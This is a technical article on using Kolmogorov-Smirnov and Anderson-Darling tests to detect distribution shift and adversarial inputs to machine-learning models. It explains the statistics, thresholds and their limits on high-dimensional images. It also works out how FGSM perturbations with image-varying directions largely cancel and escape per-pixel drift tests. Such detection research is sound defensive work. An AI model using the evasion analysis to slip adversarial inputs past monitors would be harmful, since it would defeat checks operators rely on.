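# Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Anderson-Darling tests for detecting adversarial and anomalous inputs

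## The two tests and how they are used to check a model's inputs

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) and Anderson-Darling (AD) tests check whether a sample comes from a given distribution, or whether two samples come from the same one. Andrey Kolmogorov and Nikolai Smirnov developed the KS test in the 1930s, and Theodore Anderson and Donald Darling published theirs in 1952. Both tests work on one numerical variable at a time, and neither requires the data to follow a normal distribution or any other particular one. Engineers use them to check whether the inputs a machine-learning model receives still resemble its training data. A difference between the inputs and the training data, called distribution shift, is a reason to look more closely, because a model's accuracy on old data is a poor guide to its accuracy on new data of a different kind.

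### The monitoring task

Before deploying a model, the operator stores a reference sample of some quantity measured on the training data, such as the average brightness of each image. Later the operator measures the same quantity on a batch of new inputs and runs a two-sample test of the hypothesis that the batch and the reference sample come from the same distribution. If the test rejects that hypothesis, the monitor raises an alarm. *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (2022) describes such a system for sales forecasts. The system compared the model's input features and predictions with their values at training time, on the hypothesis that a shift in either might signal a coming change in forecast quality.

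The reference sample doesn't have to stay fixed. *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (2025) uses the KS statistic to compare each feature in one batch with the same feature in the previous batch. This method suits sudden changes but can miss slow drift, because consecutive batches differ only slightly.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) distinguishes covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes, from concept drift, in which the right answer for a given input changes. Under pure concept drift, the batch and the reference have the same input distribution, so no test on inputs can detect that the model's answers have become wrong.

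Shifted batches and single odd inputs need separate checks. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes how Amazon's monitoring service can flag an individual value too many standard deviations from the mean, and how it uses a two-sample KS test, among others, to detect drift. A batch can contain too many bright images even if each image's brightness is ordinary. Conversely, one bizarre image among 200 changes the share of values at or below any point by at most 0.005, which is too small for a batch test to detect.

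Odd inputs also differ in where they come from. A natural anomaly arises without anyone intending it: fog on a road, a scratched lens, a patient from a group that the training data left out. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which dates from 2014, is a one-step way of making them. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, let $L(x,y)$ be the model's loss, a number that grows as its output gets worse. FGSM computes

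$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big),$$

so that every pixel moves by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, in whichever direction increases the loss. A person may see no difference at all. Whether the alteration leaves a mark on the distribution of anything a monitor measures depends on the quantity it measures.

Sometimes that quantity comes from the model rather than the input. A classifier typically outputs a softmax vector, a list of class probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of the class it predicts is its confidence score. The KS and AD tests take one number per input, so they can use this score even when the input is an image with thousands of pixels.

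### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic

Both tests start from the empirical distribution function. For a sample of $n$ values,

$$F_n(x) = \frac{\text{number of values at or below } x}{n}.$$

Plotted against $x$, it is a staircase that climbs from 0 to 1 and rises by $1/n$ at each value in the sample. The one-sample KS statistic is the largest vertical gap between this staircase and a fully specified distribution function $F$. The two-sample statistic is the largest gap between two staircases, $F_n$ for the reference and $G_m$ for a batch of $m$ values:

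$$D_n = \sup_x |F_n(x)-F(x)|, \qquad D_{n,m} = \sup_x |F_n(x)-G_m(x)|.$$

The two empirical distribution functions change only at data points, so checking the $n+m$ observed values is enough to find the largest gap between them.

Take five reference images with brightness 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8, and a batch of five with brightness 3, 9, 10, 11 and 12. Sorting all ten values together gives:

| Value | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
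|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference share | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Batch share | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Gap | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The largest gap is 0.8, at a brightness of 8, because the whole reference set but only one image in the batch has a brightness of 8 or less.

Two samples from the same distribution can also show a gap by chance. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one, here 0.8, if the distribution has not changed. With five values per sample, we can find it by counting. If the distribution has not changed, all 252 ways of labelling five of the ten sorted values "reference" are equally likely, and 20 of them give a gap of 0.8 or more. The p-value is therefore 20/252, or about 0.079.

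For larger samples there is a formula. As *Goodness-of-fit tests for distribution models*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, sets out, if $F$ is continuous and the sample comes from it, then for large $n$

$$P(\sqrt{n}\,D_n > x) \approx 2\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}(-1)^{j-1}e^{-2j^2x^2}.$$

What makes the test so convenient is that $F$ appears nowhere on the right. The same table of critical values serves brightness, confidence or anything else. The terms of the series shrink very fast, so for small p-values the first one is nearly the whole sum. Setting $2e^{-2x^2}=\alpha$ and solving for $x$ gives

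$$c(\alpha)=\sqrt{-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(\alpha/2)},$$

which is 1.358 for $\alpha=0.05$ and 1.628 for $\alpha=0.01$. In the two-sample case, *Comparison of two distributions*, from the same textbook, replaces $\sqrt{n}$ with $\sqrt{nm/(n+m)}$ and keeps the limit. The test therefore rejects when

$$D_{n,m} > c(\alpha)\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}.$$

For the ten images, the threshold is $1.358\times\sqrt{10/25}=0.859$, and the statistic of 0.8 is below it. The series gives a p-value of 0.082, which is close to the exact value of 0.079 even though the samples are small.

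The level $\alpha$, which the operator sets in advance, is the false-alarm rate, or the probability that the test rejects when nothing has changed. At 5% per batch, a monitor raises a false alarm about once every twenty batches, which becomes a problem when it runs for months. Power is the probability that the test rejects when the distributions differ. The operator does not set power directly, because it depends on the size and shape of the change and on the number of values.

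Batch size matters most. Against a very large reference, the 5% threshold is about $1.358/\sqrt{m}$: 0.43 for a batch of 10, 0.096 for 200, 0.014 for 10,000. For a batch of one the formula gives a threshold above 1, which no gap can reach. (An exact calculation rescues the test in that case, but all it does is flag a value in the outer 5% of the reference, the same job as a simple percentile check.)

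Statistical significance doesn't show whether a gap is harmful, and some papers use the distance without the test. Tonguz and Taschin (2025), in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, trained an agent to control the traffic lights at a simulated intersection and then changed how vehicles were spread over the eight traffic phases. They report that a distance of only 0.02 could raise travel time by about 50%. Their printed formula takes the largest difference between the shares of any one phase rather than between cumulative shares, so the number is not strictly a KS statistic. Still, a true KS distance of 0.02 would need a batch of about 4,600 values to cross the 5% threshold, so an operator with 200 would see nothing unusual.

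A monitor usually tests several quantities. If ten independent tests each run at 5%, the chance that at least one gives a false alarm is $1-0.95^{10}$, about 40%. The Bonferroni correction runs each of $K$ tests at level $\alpha/K$. The probability that at least one test rejects cannot exceed the sum of their individual rejection probabilities, so the overall false-alarm rate stays at or below $\alpha$, however the quantities depend on one another. For ten tests at an overall 5%, $c(0.005)=1.731$ and the threshold for a batch of 200 rises from 0.096 to 0.122. Testing each of the thousands of coordinates in an image would raise the threshold considerably further.

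### The Anderson-Darling statistic

The KS statistic keeps one gap and throws the others away. The AD statistic adds up the squared gaps along the whole line and gives each a weight:

$$A_n^2 = n\int \frac{\big(F_n(x)-F(x)\big)^2}{F(x)\,\big(1-F(x)\big)}\,dF(x).$$

The weight $1/(F(1-F))$ equals 4 at the median of the reference, where $F=0.5$. At the 99th percentile it is 101 and at the 99.9th it is 1,001.

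At a fixed point $x$, the height of the staircase varies from sample to sample with variance $F(1-F)/n$, which is largest in the middle of the distribution and shrinks towards zero at both ends. Dividing each squared gap by $F(1-F)$ therefore measures it relative to the variation that chance alone would produce at that point.

Nobody evaluates the integral directly. Write $U_{(i)}$ for the reference distribution function at the $i$-th smallest value of the sample. The integral then reduces to a sum, which NIST's *Anderson-Darling Test*, a page of the American standards institute's statistics handbook, gives in this form:

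$$A_n^2 = -n-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2i-1)\Big[\ln U_{(i)}+\ln\big(1-U_{(n+1-i)}\big)\Big].$$

The logarithms make the statistic sensitive to extreme values. As a value moves far into the upper tail, its $U$ approaches 1, $\ln(1-U)$ falls without limit and the statistic grows. This is a problem when the reference is only a stored sample, because any batch value larger than everything in the sample has $U=1$ and makes the statistic infinite.

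The two-sample version avoids that by measuring the weight on the pooled data. Let $N=n+m$, sort all the values together, and let $M_i$ be the number of reference values among the $i$ smallest. Then, if no two values are equal,

$$A_{n,m}^2=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\frac{(M_iN-n\,i)^2}{i\,(N-i)}.$$

For the ten brightness values, the AD statistic is 2.14. The 5% critical value is 2.49 for large samples, so the AD test also does not reject the null hypothesis, though both samples are too small for that threshold to be reliable.

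Fritz Scholz and Michael Stephens extended the statistic in 1987 to $k$ samples at once, which lets an operator ask whether, say, a week of daily batches all come from one distribution. With $n_s$ values in sample $s$, of which $M_{si}$ are among the $i$ smallest of all $N$,

$$A_{k}^2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{k}\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\frac{(N M_{si}-i\,n_s)^2}{i\,(N-i)}.$$

For $k=2$ this is the two-sample formula again. For more samples the critical value rises with $k$, so 2.49 no longer applies.

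The Anderson-Darling critical values took more work to compute than those of the KS test. If the distribution of the inputs has not changed, $A_n^2$ behaves for large $n$ like $\sum_j Y_j/(j(j+1))$, where each $Y_j$ is the square of an independent standard normal variable. The sum has mean 1, but its distribution has no simple formula. Marsaglia and Marsaglia's *Evaluating the Anderson-Darling Distribution* (2004) notes that the few percentiles published earlier came from numerical integration and other approximations, and gives a fast series for computing them. For large samples, the critical values are 1.93 for a 10% false-alarm rate, 2.49 for 5% and 3.86 for 1%.

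### A change confined to the tail

The two statistics can give very different results for the same batch. Suppose an operator knows the reference distribution exactly and receives a batch of 200 values, with 95% drawn from the reference and 5% from above its 99.9th percentile. The batch has about ten values above that percentile, whereas 200 values drawn from the reference would include 0.2 on average.

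Let $u=F(x)$ be the fraction of the reference at or below $x$. Up to $u=0.999$, the batch's distribution function is $0.95u$, so the underlying gap between the two distribution functions is $0.05u$. The gap is largest at $u=0.999$, where it reaches 0.04995. The KS threshold for 200 values is 0.096, nearly twice that. Sampling noise will push some batches above the threshold, but the KS test misses most batches of this kind.

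For the AD statistic, the part of the integral below the 99.9th percentile is

$$200\int_0^{0.999}\frac{(0.05u)^2}{u(1-u)}\,du = 0.5\,(\ln 1000-0.999)=2.95.$$

If the extra values are distributed over the top 0.1% in the same way as the reference values, the region above $u=0.999$ adds another 0.25, bringing the shift's total contribution to 3.2. Ordinary sampling noise adds roughly 1, so a typical batch of this kind has a statistic above 4, compared with a critical value of 2.49.

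About 2.5 of the 3.2 comes from the top tenth of the reference distribution. For a sample of 200, the empirical distribution function has a standard deviation of about 0.035 at the median, so a gap of 0.05 there would be unremarkable. At the 99.9th percentile the standard deviation is only 0.0022, and the same gap is 22 standard deviations. The KS test uses one threshold everywhere, which must be high enough to allow for the noise near the median.

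The AD test's advantage depends on knowing the tail of the reference distribution. If the operator has a stored reference of 10,000 values instead of an exact distribution, the two-sample formula reduces the shift's contribution from 3.2 to about 2.8. With only 200 reference values, which usually include none above the distribution's 99.9th percentile, the contribution drops to about 0.8, and the AD test will also miss most such batches.

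Simulations point the same way for less extreme changes. In 2011 Engmann and Cousineau, in *Comparing Distributions*, compared the tests on pairs of curves with roughly equal mean and variance that differed mainly in the tails, drawing 16 values from each curve 10,000 times. On the easiest of six pairs the AD test found a difference in 56% of runs and the KS test in 17%. On the hardest the figures were 5% and 0.5%, so there the AD test did no better than its own false-alarm rate. They also counted how many values per sample each test needs for 80% power, here for changes of medium size:

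| Change | AD test | KS test |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of half a standard deviation | 61 | 92 |
| Change of scale | 116 | 161 |
| Change of asymmetry | 100 | 190 |

The AD test's lead at 16 values is probably partly due to the KS test being too cautious. According to the abstract and conclusion, the KS test's false-alarm rate is below the intended 5%, and a test that rejects less often has less power. (The running text lists the low rates, 1.2% at 16 values and 3.3% at 64, under the AD test, but the labels look swapped.) This effect should be smaller at the sample sizes in the table, where the AD test still needs fewer values in every row.

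The KS test shows where the largest gap lies. Unlike the AD test, it also has a one-sided version, which is useful to an operator who only cares whether values have gone up.

### What the critical values take for granted

The formulas assume that the values are independent draws, but camera frames or messages from one user are often not independent. Suppose a batch of 200 contains 50 distinct images, each appearing four times in nearly identical form. Its empirical distribution is effectively that of a sample of 50, for which the 5% threshold is 0.19, but the formula with $m=200$ gives 0.096. Nearly three quarters of such batches will exceed 0.096 even when the input distribution has not changed.

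They also assume that the operator fixed the reference in advance. If someone estimates the reference from the batch under test, by fitting a normal curve to it and then testing the fit, the curve follows the data and the statistic comes out too small. NIST therefore gives a 5% critical value of 0.752 for an AD test of normality where the mean and standard deviation come from the sample, and a test that used 2.49 instead would hardly ever reject.

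The third assumption is that values are continuous, so that no two are exactly equal. Images often violate it because a pixel takes one of only 256 levels, and a corner pixel in a set of handwritten digits may be black in nearly every image. Ties can make a p-value too low or too high. *Goodness-of-fit tests for distribution models* gives an example with 100 values drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 5, which produces only whole numbers, and tested against that same distribution. The standard KS routine gives a gap of 0.206 and a p-value of 0.0004, which is a false alarm. A routine written for discrete data gives 0.032 and 0.9999. The standard formula also measures the gap just below each value. The reference has not yet jumped there, but the formula counts the jump (about 0.18 at the value 5) as a discrepancy.

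With two samples, the KS error is usually in the opposite direction. If a pixel is black in 80% of the images in each sample, both empirical distribution functions rise by 0.8 in a single step, which leaves little room for them to differ elsewhere. The largest gap between them therefore tends to be smaller than it would be for continuous data, so the p-value comes out too high and the test loses power.

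The AD test's result depends heavily on how the code handles tied values. The program in Engmann and Cousineau's appendix counts all tied values at once in the reference but one at a time in the pooled sample. This is harmless for continuous data, which they recommend it for, but the program would return a statistic of about 2,200 for two identical samples of 200 black pixels each.

A permutation test handles ties correctly. The operator pools the two samples, randomly reassigns the labels "reference" and "batch" many times, and recomputes the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of reshuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the original. The same counting gave 20 out of 252 for the ten images, and it doesn't assume continuous data. The test still needs independent draws, or at least values whose order carries no information, and it requires computing the statistic a few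 hundred or a few thousand times instead of once.

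## Why the tests weaken on high-dimensional inputs such as images

A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 coordinates, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The KS and AD tests take one number per input, so an operator who wants to compare whole images can either use a multivariate version, which looks at all the coordinates jointly, or test each coordinate separately. Multivariate versions have no single order to sort by, and computing them soon becomes impossible as the number of coordinates grows. Separate tests miss changes in how the coordinates vary together, need a stricter threshold because there are so many of them, and often miss small changes spread over the whole image.

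### No single order

In one dimension, the gap between two samples is the same size whether we sort values upwards or downwards, because the share of values above $x$ is one minus the share at or below it.

With two coordinates the obvious replacement is the joint distribution function, the share of points whose first coordinate is at most $x$ and whose second is at most $y$. Here direction does matter. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are each either dark or bright:

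| | Reference | Batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both dark | 10% | 30% |
| Only the left one bright | 70% | 30% |
| Only the right one bright | 10% | 10% |
| Both bright | 10% | 30% |

If we order both pixels from dark to bright, we use the joint distribution function to compare three shares: both pixels dark (0.1 against 0.3), left pixel dark (0.2 against 0.4) and right pixel dark (0.8 against 0.6). The largest gap is 0.2. If we reverse the order for the left pixel only, the comparison includes the share with the left pixel bright and the right pixel dark (0.7 against 0.3), and the largest gap is 0.4.

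The astronomer John Peacock proposed in 1983 to try every ordering and keep the largest gap. A point divides the plane into four quadrants, and his statistic compares the two samples' shares in each quadrant, for every position of the point. In $d$ dimensions there are $2^d$ such regions. *Validation of Bayesian posterior distributions using a multidimensional Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* (2014) notes that only $2^d-1$ of the shares can vary freely, because they add up to 1. For 3,072 coordinates, $2^d$ has 925 digits.

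The number of possible corner positions also grows with dimension. In one dimension the largest gap is always at a data point, but in several dimensions the corner with the largest gap can take its first coordinate from one data point and its second from another. Two samples of 200 give up to $400^2=160{,}000$ corners in the plane, 64 million in three dimensions and about $10^{26}$ in ten. Peacock's test is therefore used mainly in low dimensions. *Stealing galaxies from galaxy clusters* (2025) applies it to two-dimensional data, and *Are Made and Missed Different* (2024), a comparison of basketball players' successful and failed shots, describes it as hard to extend beyond two dimensions because of the computation required.

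Giovanni Fasano and Alberto Franceschini published a shortcut in 1987 that places corners only at data points. This leaves $2^d n$ regions for $n$ points, which is manageable in two or three dimensions. *Efficient and Stable Multi-Dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance* (Jacobs and Phillips, 2025) shows that the shortcut can also make the statistic unstable. In one example, nearly all the points lie close to a diagonal line. One stretch of the line contains 20% of the batch, then 40% of the reference sample, then another 20% of the batch, and the samples balance elsewhere. A quadrant with its corner on the line contains all the points on one side of that corner, so the largest gap is 0.2. A quadrant with its corner away from the line can contain the middle group alone, which gives a gap of 0.4. A single rare data point in the right place supplies that corner, so adding or removing it doubles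 or halves the statistic.

Jacobs and Phillips built these cases on purpose and call them pathological. The shortcut may do little harm on ordinary data. *A comparative study of host galaxy properties between Fast Radio Bursts* (2020) describes it as causing no loss of power.

### No common table of critical values

In one dimension, the KS test can use the same threshold for every continuous distribution. Let $F$ be the cumulative distribution function of the reference distribution. Replacing each value $x$ with $F(x)$ preserves the order of the values, so the KS statistic doesn't change. If the data come from $F$, the new values are uniform between 0 and 1. We can transform each coordinate of an image in the same way, but this doesn't remove the dependence between coordinates, and the threshold varies with that dependence.

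For two pixels and a joint distribution function with a single ordering, the correct threshold depends on how the pixels are related. If they are always equal, all the points lie on a diagonal and the statistic is the ordinary KS statistic, with a 5% threshold of $1.358/\sqrt m$ for a batch of $m$ against a known reference. If they are independent, the joint statistic is still at least as large as each pixel's own KS statistic, because setting one pixel's cutoff to the top of its range leaves a condition only on the other. The probability that neither pixel's KS statistic exceeds $1.358/\sqrt m$ is $0.95^2$, so an operator using that threshold would get false alarms on at least 9.75% of batches. The correct 5% threshold is at least $1.48/\sqrt m$.

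Fasano and Franceschini dealt with this by simulation. They fitted a cubic polynomial in the sample size, the correlation and the significance level, which *The Dynamics of Poor Systems of Galaxies* uses directly. The approximation seems to work well in two dimensions. According to *Validation of Bayesian posterior distributions*, simulations gave nearly the same null distribution for quite different data with the same correlation. But 3,072 coordinates have about 4.7 million pairwise correlations, too many to tabulate critical values for every combination.

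The Rosenblatt transform is one way to recover a common null distribution, and *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data* (2026) applies it before a simplified KS test. It replaces $x_1$ with its distribution function $F(x_1)$, then $x_2$ with its distribution function given $x_1$, and so on. If the reference distribution is correct, the transformed values are independent and uniform. The transform requires the distribution of every coordinate given all the earlier ones, which no one knows exactly for images.

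A permutation test also works without a table, but it is slow. Jacobs and Phillips ran one with 100 reshuffles on two-dimensional uniform data, with a small bump making up 3% of one sample, and it took about 10,000 seconds to reach full power. Their own method, which approximates the joint KS distance on a grid and needs no reshuffling, took under 3 seconds.

That method has a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate, but the guarantee is expensive. For 1,000 points per sample in two dimensions, their formula gives a 5% threshold of 0.30, compared with 0.061 for the ordinary KS test in one dimension. (They report about the same power as the permutation test, which is hard to square with this formula. Their test reached full power against a 1% bump with about 700,000 points per sample, where the formula gives a threshold of 0.016. A 1% bump cannot move the joint distribution function by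 more than 0.01.)

Jacobs and Phillips also show that a sample size proportional to $d$ is enough to estimate the joint KS distance to a given accuracy, whereas an earlier survey gave a requirement exponential in $d$. Computing time is the harder limit. They give algorithms whose running time is nearly proportional to the sample size in up to four dimensions, and show that doing the same in more than four would disprove a widely held conjecture in computer science.

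### Changes that no single coordinate shows

Running the ordinary test on every coordinate avoids all of these problems. But each test uses only a marginal distribution, the distribution of a single coordinate, which doesn't show how that coordinate varies with the others.

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be standard normal variables with correlation $\rho$. Whatever $\rho$ is, each of them alone has mean 0 and variance 1. If $\rho$ is 0 in the reference and 0.9 in the batch, a KS or AD test on either coordinate rejects no more often than its false-alarm rate, even with a million values. Combinations of the two do change, because $X_1+X_2$ has variance $2+2\rho$ and $X_1-X_2$ has variance $2-2\rho$:

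| Quantity tested | Variance in reference | Variance in batch | KS distance | Batch size at which the distance reaches the 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ or $X_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | never |
| $X_1+X_2$ | 2 | 3.8 | 0.077 | about 310 |
| $X_1-X_2$ | 2 | 0.2 | 0.252 | about 30 |

Tests on single pixels can miss even drastic changes to images. Suppose we build each new image by copying every pixel from the same position in a different, randomly chosen training image. Each pixel keeps its marginal distribution, but the result is coloured noise with no object in it. No collection of single-pixel tests can distinguish a batch of these images from a batch of photographs.

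To catch such changes, the operator has to test combinations of coordinates. *Two-Sample Smooth Tests for the Equality of Distributions* (2015) builds on the fact that two multivariate distributions are equal exactly when all their one-dimensional projections are equal. A projection reduces an input $x$ to the weighted sum $\theta_1x_1+\dots+\theta_dx_d$, where the weight vector $\theta$ has length 1. Coordinate-wise tests use only the $d$ projections along the axes.

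Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2024), in *Refereeing the Referees*, define a "sliced" KS statistic that averages over $K$ randomly chosen directions:

$$t_{\mathrm{SKS}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{\theta}\sqrt{\frac{nm}{n+m}}\;\sup_u\big|F_n^{\theta}(u)-G_m^{\theta}(u)\big|,$$

where $F_n^\theta$ and $G_m^\theta$ are the empirical distribution functions of the two samples after projection. They estimate its null distribution by applying it repeatedly to samples from the reference. They compared it with several other tests, including one based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between multivariate distributions computed from pairwise similarities. On simulated data in 5, 20 and 100 dimensions, and on particle-physics data, they found that tests built from one-dimensional comparisons were generally about as sensitive as the multivariate ones and much cheaper to compute.

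Projecting onto random directions works best when the relationships among many coordinates change at once. If 100 standard normal coordinates start out independent and then one pair becomes correlated at 0.9, the variance of a projection onto a unit vector $\theta$ goes from 1 to $1+1.8\,\theta_1\theta_2$, where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the vector's components for that pair. In a random direction $|\theta_1\theta_2|$ is typically below 1/100, so the variance changes by about 1%.

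Searching instead for the direction along which the samples differ most is reasonable in one or two dimensions, but it fails when the images have 3,072 coordinates and there are no more than 3,073 of them in total. There is then almost always a direction that projects all the reference images to one value and all the batch images to another, so the largest KS gap is 1 whether or not anything has changed.

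### The price of many tests

With a test on each of $K$ coordinates, putting the Bonferroni level $\alpha/K$ into the formula for the KS threshold gives

$$c(\alpha/K)^2=\tfrac12\ln\frac{2K}{\alpha}=c(\alpha)^2+\tfrac12\ln K.$$

The threshold is $c/\sqrt m$ against a very large reference, so the batch size needed to reach a given gap is proportional to $c^2$. Compared with a single test, it grows by the factor

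$$1+\frac{\ln K}{\ln(2/\alpha)}.$$

For an overall false-alarm rate of 5%:

| Coordinates tested | $c$ | Threshold for a batch of 200 | Batch size relative to one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 0.096 | 1 |
| 784 (28×28, grey) | 2.28 | 0.161 | 2.8 |
| 3,072 (32×32, colour) | 2.42 | 0.171 | 3.2 |
| 150,528 (224×224, colour) | 2.79 | 0.198 | 4.2 |

The correction therefore increases the required batch size less than its reputation suggests. The large colour image needs 49 times as many tests as the small one, but a batch only 1.3 times as large.

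Correlated pixels make the correction stricter than necessary, but only slightly. If the 3,072 coordinates came in groups of four identical values, 768 tests would be enough, and $c$ would fall from 2.42 to 2.27. The test would then need about 12% fewer images.

The formula is also safe at the tiny significance levels the correction requires. With 3,072 tests, each runs at a level of about 0.000016, where a large-sample approximation might fail. But Jacobs and Phillips cite a bound that holds for every sample size, $P(D_n\ge\varepsilon)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, from Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz, with a constant that Massart later settled. The corrected threshold therefore keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% even for small batches, when the reference distribution is known.

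The problem is worse for permutation tests because the smallest p-value that $B$ reshuffles can give is $1/(B+1)$. A separate permutation test on each of 3,072 coordinates therefore needs more than 61,000 reshuffles before any of them can reject. Reshuffling whole images and recording the largest KS statistic across all coordinates each time takes much less computation. A few hundred reshuffles then give one threshold for the maximum, which also accounts for the correlation between pixels because each image stays intact.

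In *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022), Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues measured how irrelevant features affect the power of other kinds of test. One feature was normally distributed with variance 1 in both datasets, with mean 0 in the reference data and 0.24 in the new data. They added independent standard normal noise features, with the same distribution in both datasets, until each input had $d$ features. The added noise doesn't change the divergence between the two distributions, so any loss of power comes from the dimension alone. They estimated power at a false-alarm rate of 5% from 200 simulations per setting, with training and test sets of 500.

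Maia Polo and colleagues' method, DetectShift, trains a classifier to tell the two datasets apart and uses its output to estimate how far their distributions diverge. They compared it with another classifier-based test and with a method that sorts the data into bins and compares the counts, and DetectShift had the highest power throughout. The binning method was no better with 4 features than the classifier-based methods were with 400. The number of bins grows geometrically with the number of features, and they stopped at 4 because with 5 or more they expected fewer than two data points per bin.

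They included the KS test only in a separate comparison with a single feature, where it had about the same power as DetectShift. The formulas above can be used to estimate how it would have performed with added noise. A mean shift of 0.24 standard deviations gives a KS distance of 0.095. With 500 values in each sample, the threshold is 0.086 for one feature and 0.139 for 400 after correction. The KS test would therefore probably detect the shift in most runs with one feature and miss it in most runs with 400. Detecting the same shift with 400 features would take only 2.6 times as much data as with one.

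### Small changes spread over the whole image

Adversarial examples are harder to detect because they change each pixel so little. FGSM often moves each pixel by a step $\varepsilon$ of only 8/255, or 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose a pixel's brightness is uniform between 0 and 1, so that $F(x)=x$. If every image in a batch of $m$ has this pixel raised by $\varepsilon=0.031$, the distribution function becomes $G(x)=F(x-\varepsilon)=x-\varepsilon$ over nearly the whole range, and the gap between $F$ and $G$ is 0.031. The threshold for a single test is $1.358/\sqrt m$, which falls to 0.031 at about 1,900 images. With 3,072 tests, the corrected threshold is $2.42/\sqrt m$, which falls to 0.031 at about 6,000 images.

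With 6,000 images, the test is almost certain to detect the change in any given pixel. With fewer images, sampling noise can help push a pixel past the detection threshold, and the chance of detection reaches one half at about 3,400. If all 3,072 pixels change, fewer images are needed to detect a change in at least one of them. If the pixels were independent, about 150 images would give an even chance, even though each pixel would have only about a 1 in 4,400 chance of crossing the threshold. Neighbouring pixels in real images are strongly correlated, so the number needed for an even chance is somewhere between 150 and 3,400.

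All of this assumes that the pixel moves the same way in every image. FGSM takes the direction from the gradient of the loss, which differs from image to image. Suppose a pixel goes up in half the images and down in the other half, regardless of its original brightness. Then

$$G(x)=\tfrac12F(x-\varepsilon)+\tfrac12F(x+\varepsilon).$$

Let $f$ be the pixel's density, the slope of $F$, and suppose it is smooth. Expanding both terms around $x$ gives

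$$F(x\pm\varepsilon)= F(x)\pm\varepsilon f(x)+\tfrac12\varepsilon^2f'(x)\pm\cdots$$

The terms in $\varepsilon$ have opposite signs and cancel. The gap that remains is

$$G(x)-F(x)\approx\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^2f'(x).$$

For a bell-shaped pixel distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25, the largest value of $|f'|$ is about 3.9, and the gap is 0.0019. Reaching the corrected threshold in that pixel would take about 1.6 million images. If the same pixel moved in a constant direction, the gap would be 0.050 and about 2,300 images would be enough. The difference in required batch size grows as the attack gets weaker, because halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by 4 when the direction is constant and by 16 when it is random.

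If a pixel's brightness is uniformly distributed, its density is flat, so the $\varepsilon^2$ term vanishes in the interior, but the expansion fails at both ends, where the density jumps. If the attack clips brightness at 0, the pixel ends up exactly black in a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of the images, about 1.6%. The KS test needs about 24,000 images to detect that gap after correction. The AD test should need fewer because it gives more weight to the ends of the range.

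The cancellation also depends on an even balance of directions. Let $s(x)$ be the average direction among images whose pixel had brightness $x$, counting up as $+1$ and down as $-1$. The general formula is

$$G(x)-F(x)\approx-\varepsilon\,s(x)f(x)+\tfrac12\varepsilon^2f'(x).$$

If an attack raises the pixel with the bell-shaped distribution in 60% of images and lowers it in 40%, regardless of its brightness, $s$ is 0.2 and the largest gap is about 0.0105. The test then needs a little over 50,000 images to reach the corrected threshold, instead of 1.6 million. If the attacker adds the same pattern to every image, $s=\pm1$ at each pixel and the changes don't cancel.

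### What dimension reduction can cure

Dimension reduction maps each input to a few numbers and tests those instead. If each input is reduced to a single number, the operator can sort the values, and the ordinary KS threshold applies again as long as the values are continuous and the mapping does not depend on which images are in the batch. If the mapping is a trained model, the reference values should come from images outside its training set. A classifier is often more confident on images it has trained on, so its scores on those would differ from its scores on new images even if the input distribution had not shifted.

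Summarizing each image in 32 numbers instead of using all 3,072 coordinates also reduces the number of tests. This modestly lowers the required batch size, from 3.2 to 1.9 times that of a single test.

Whether a test detects changed correlations depends on which summary it uses. For the two normal variables above, detecting the change takes about 30 images with their difference and about 310 with their sum. *Are Made and Missed Different* describes tests that reduce each point to its depth, a measure of how central it is, and compare the depths. If depth depends only on distance from the centre, these tests cannot detect a shift that moves all the points to one side of the centre but leaves each point's distance from it unchanged.

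The same holds for small, spread-out changes, where a good summary can improve detection far more than the correction reduces it. For example, a classifier might choose between two classes by the sign of a score $w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d$. FGSM lowers the score of an image from the positive class by moving each pixel by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, and it moves each pixel the opposite way for the other class. If the classes are equally common and each pixel is only weakly related to the class, each pixel goes up in about half the images, so its marginal distribution hardly changes.

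The score of every image, however, moves by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$ towards the wrong class. If the 3,072 weights are equal in size and the pixels vary independently within each class with a standard deviation of 0.25, then $\varepsilon = 0.031$ moves the score by $(0.031/0.25)\sqrt{3072}$, or about 7, of its standard deviations. Average brightness, another one-number summary, doesn't change if half the weights are positive and half negative.

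## SafeML: comparing every input feature with the training data

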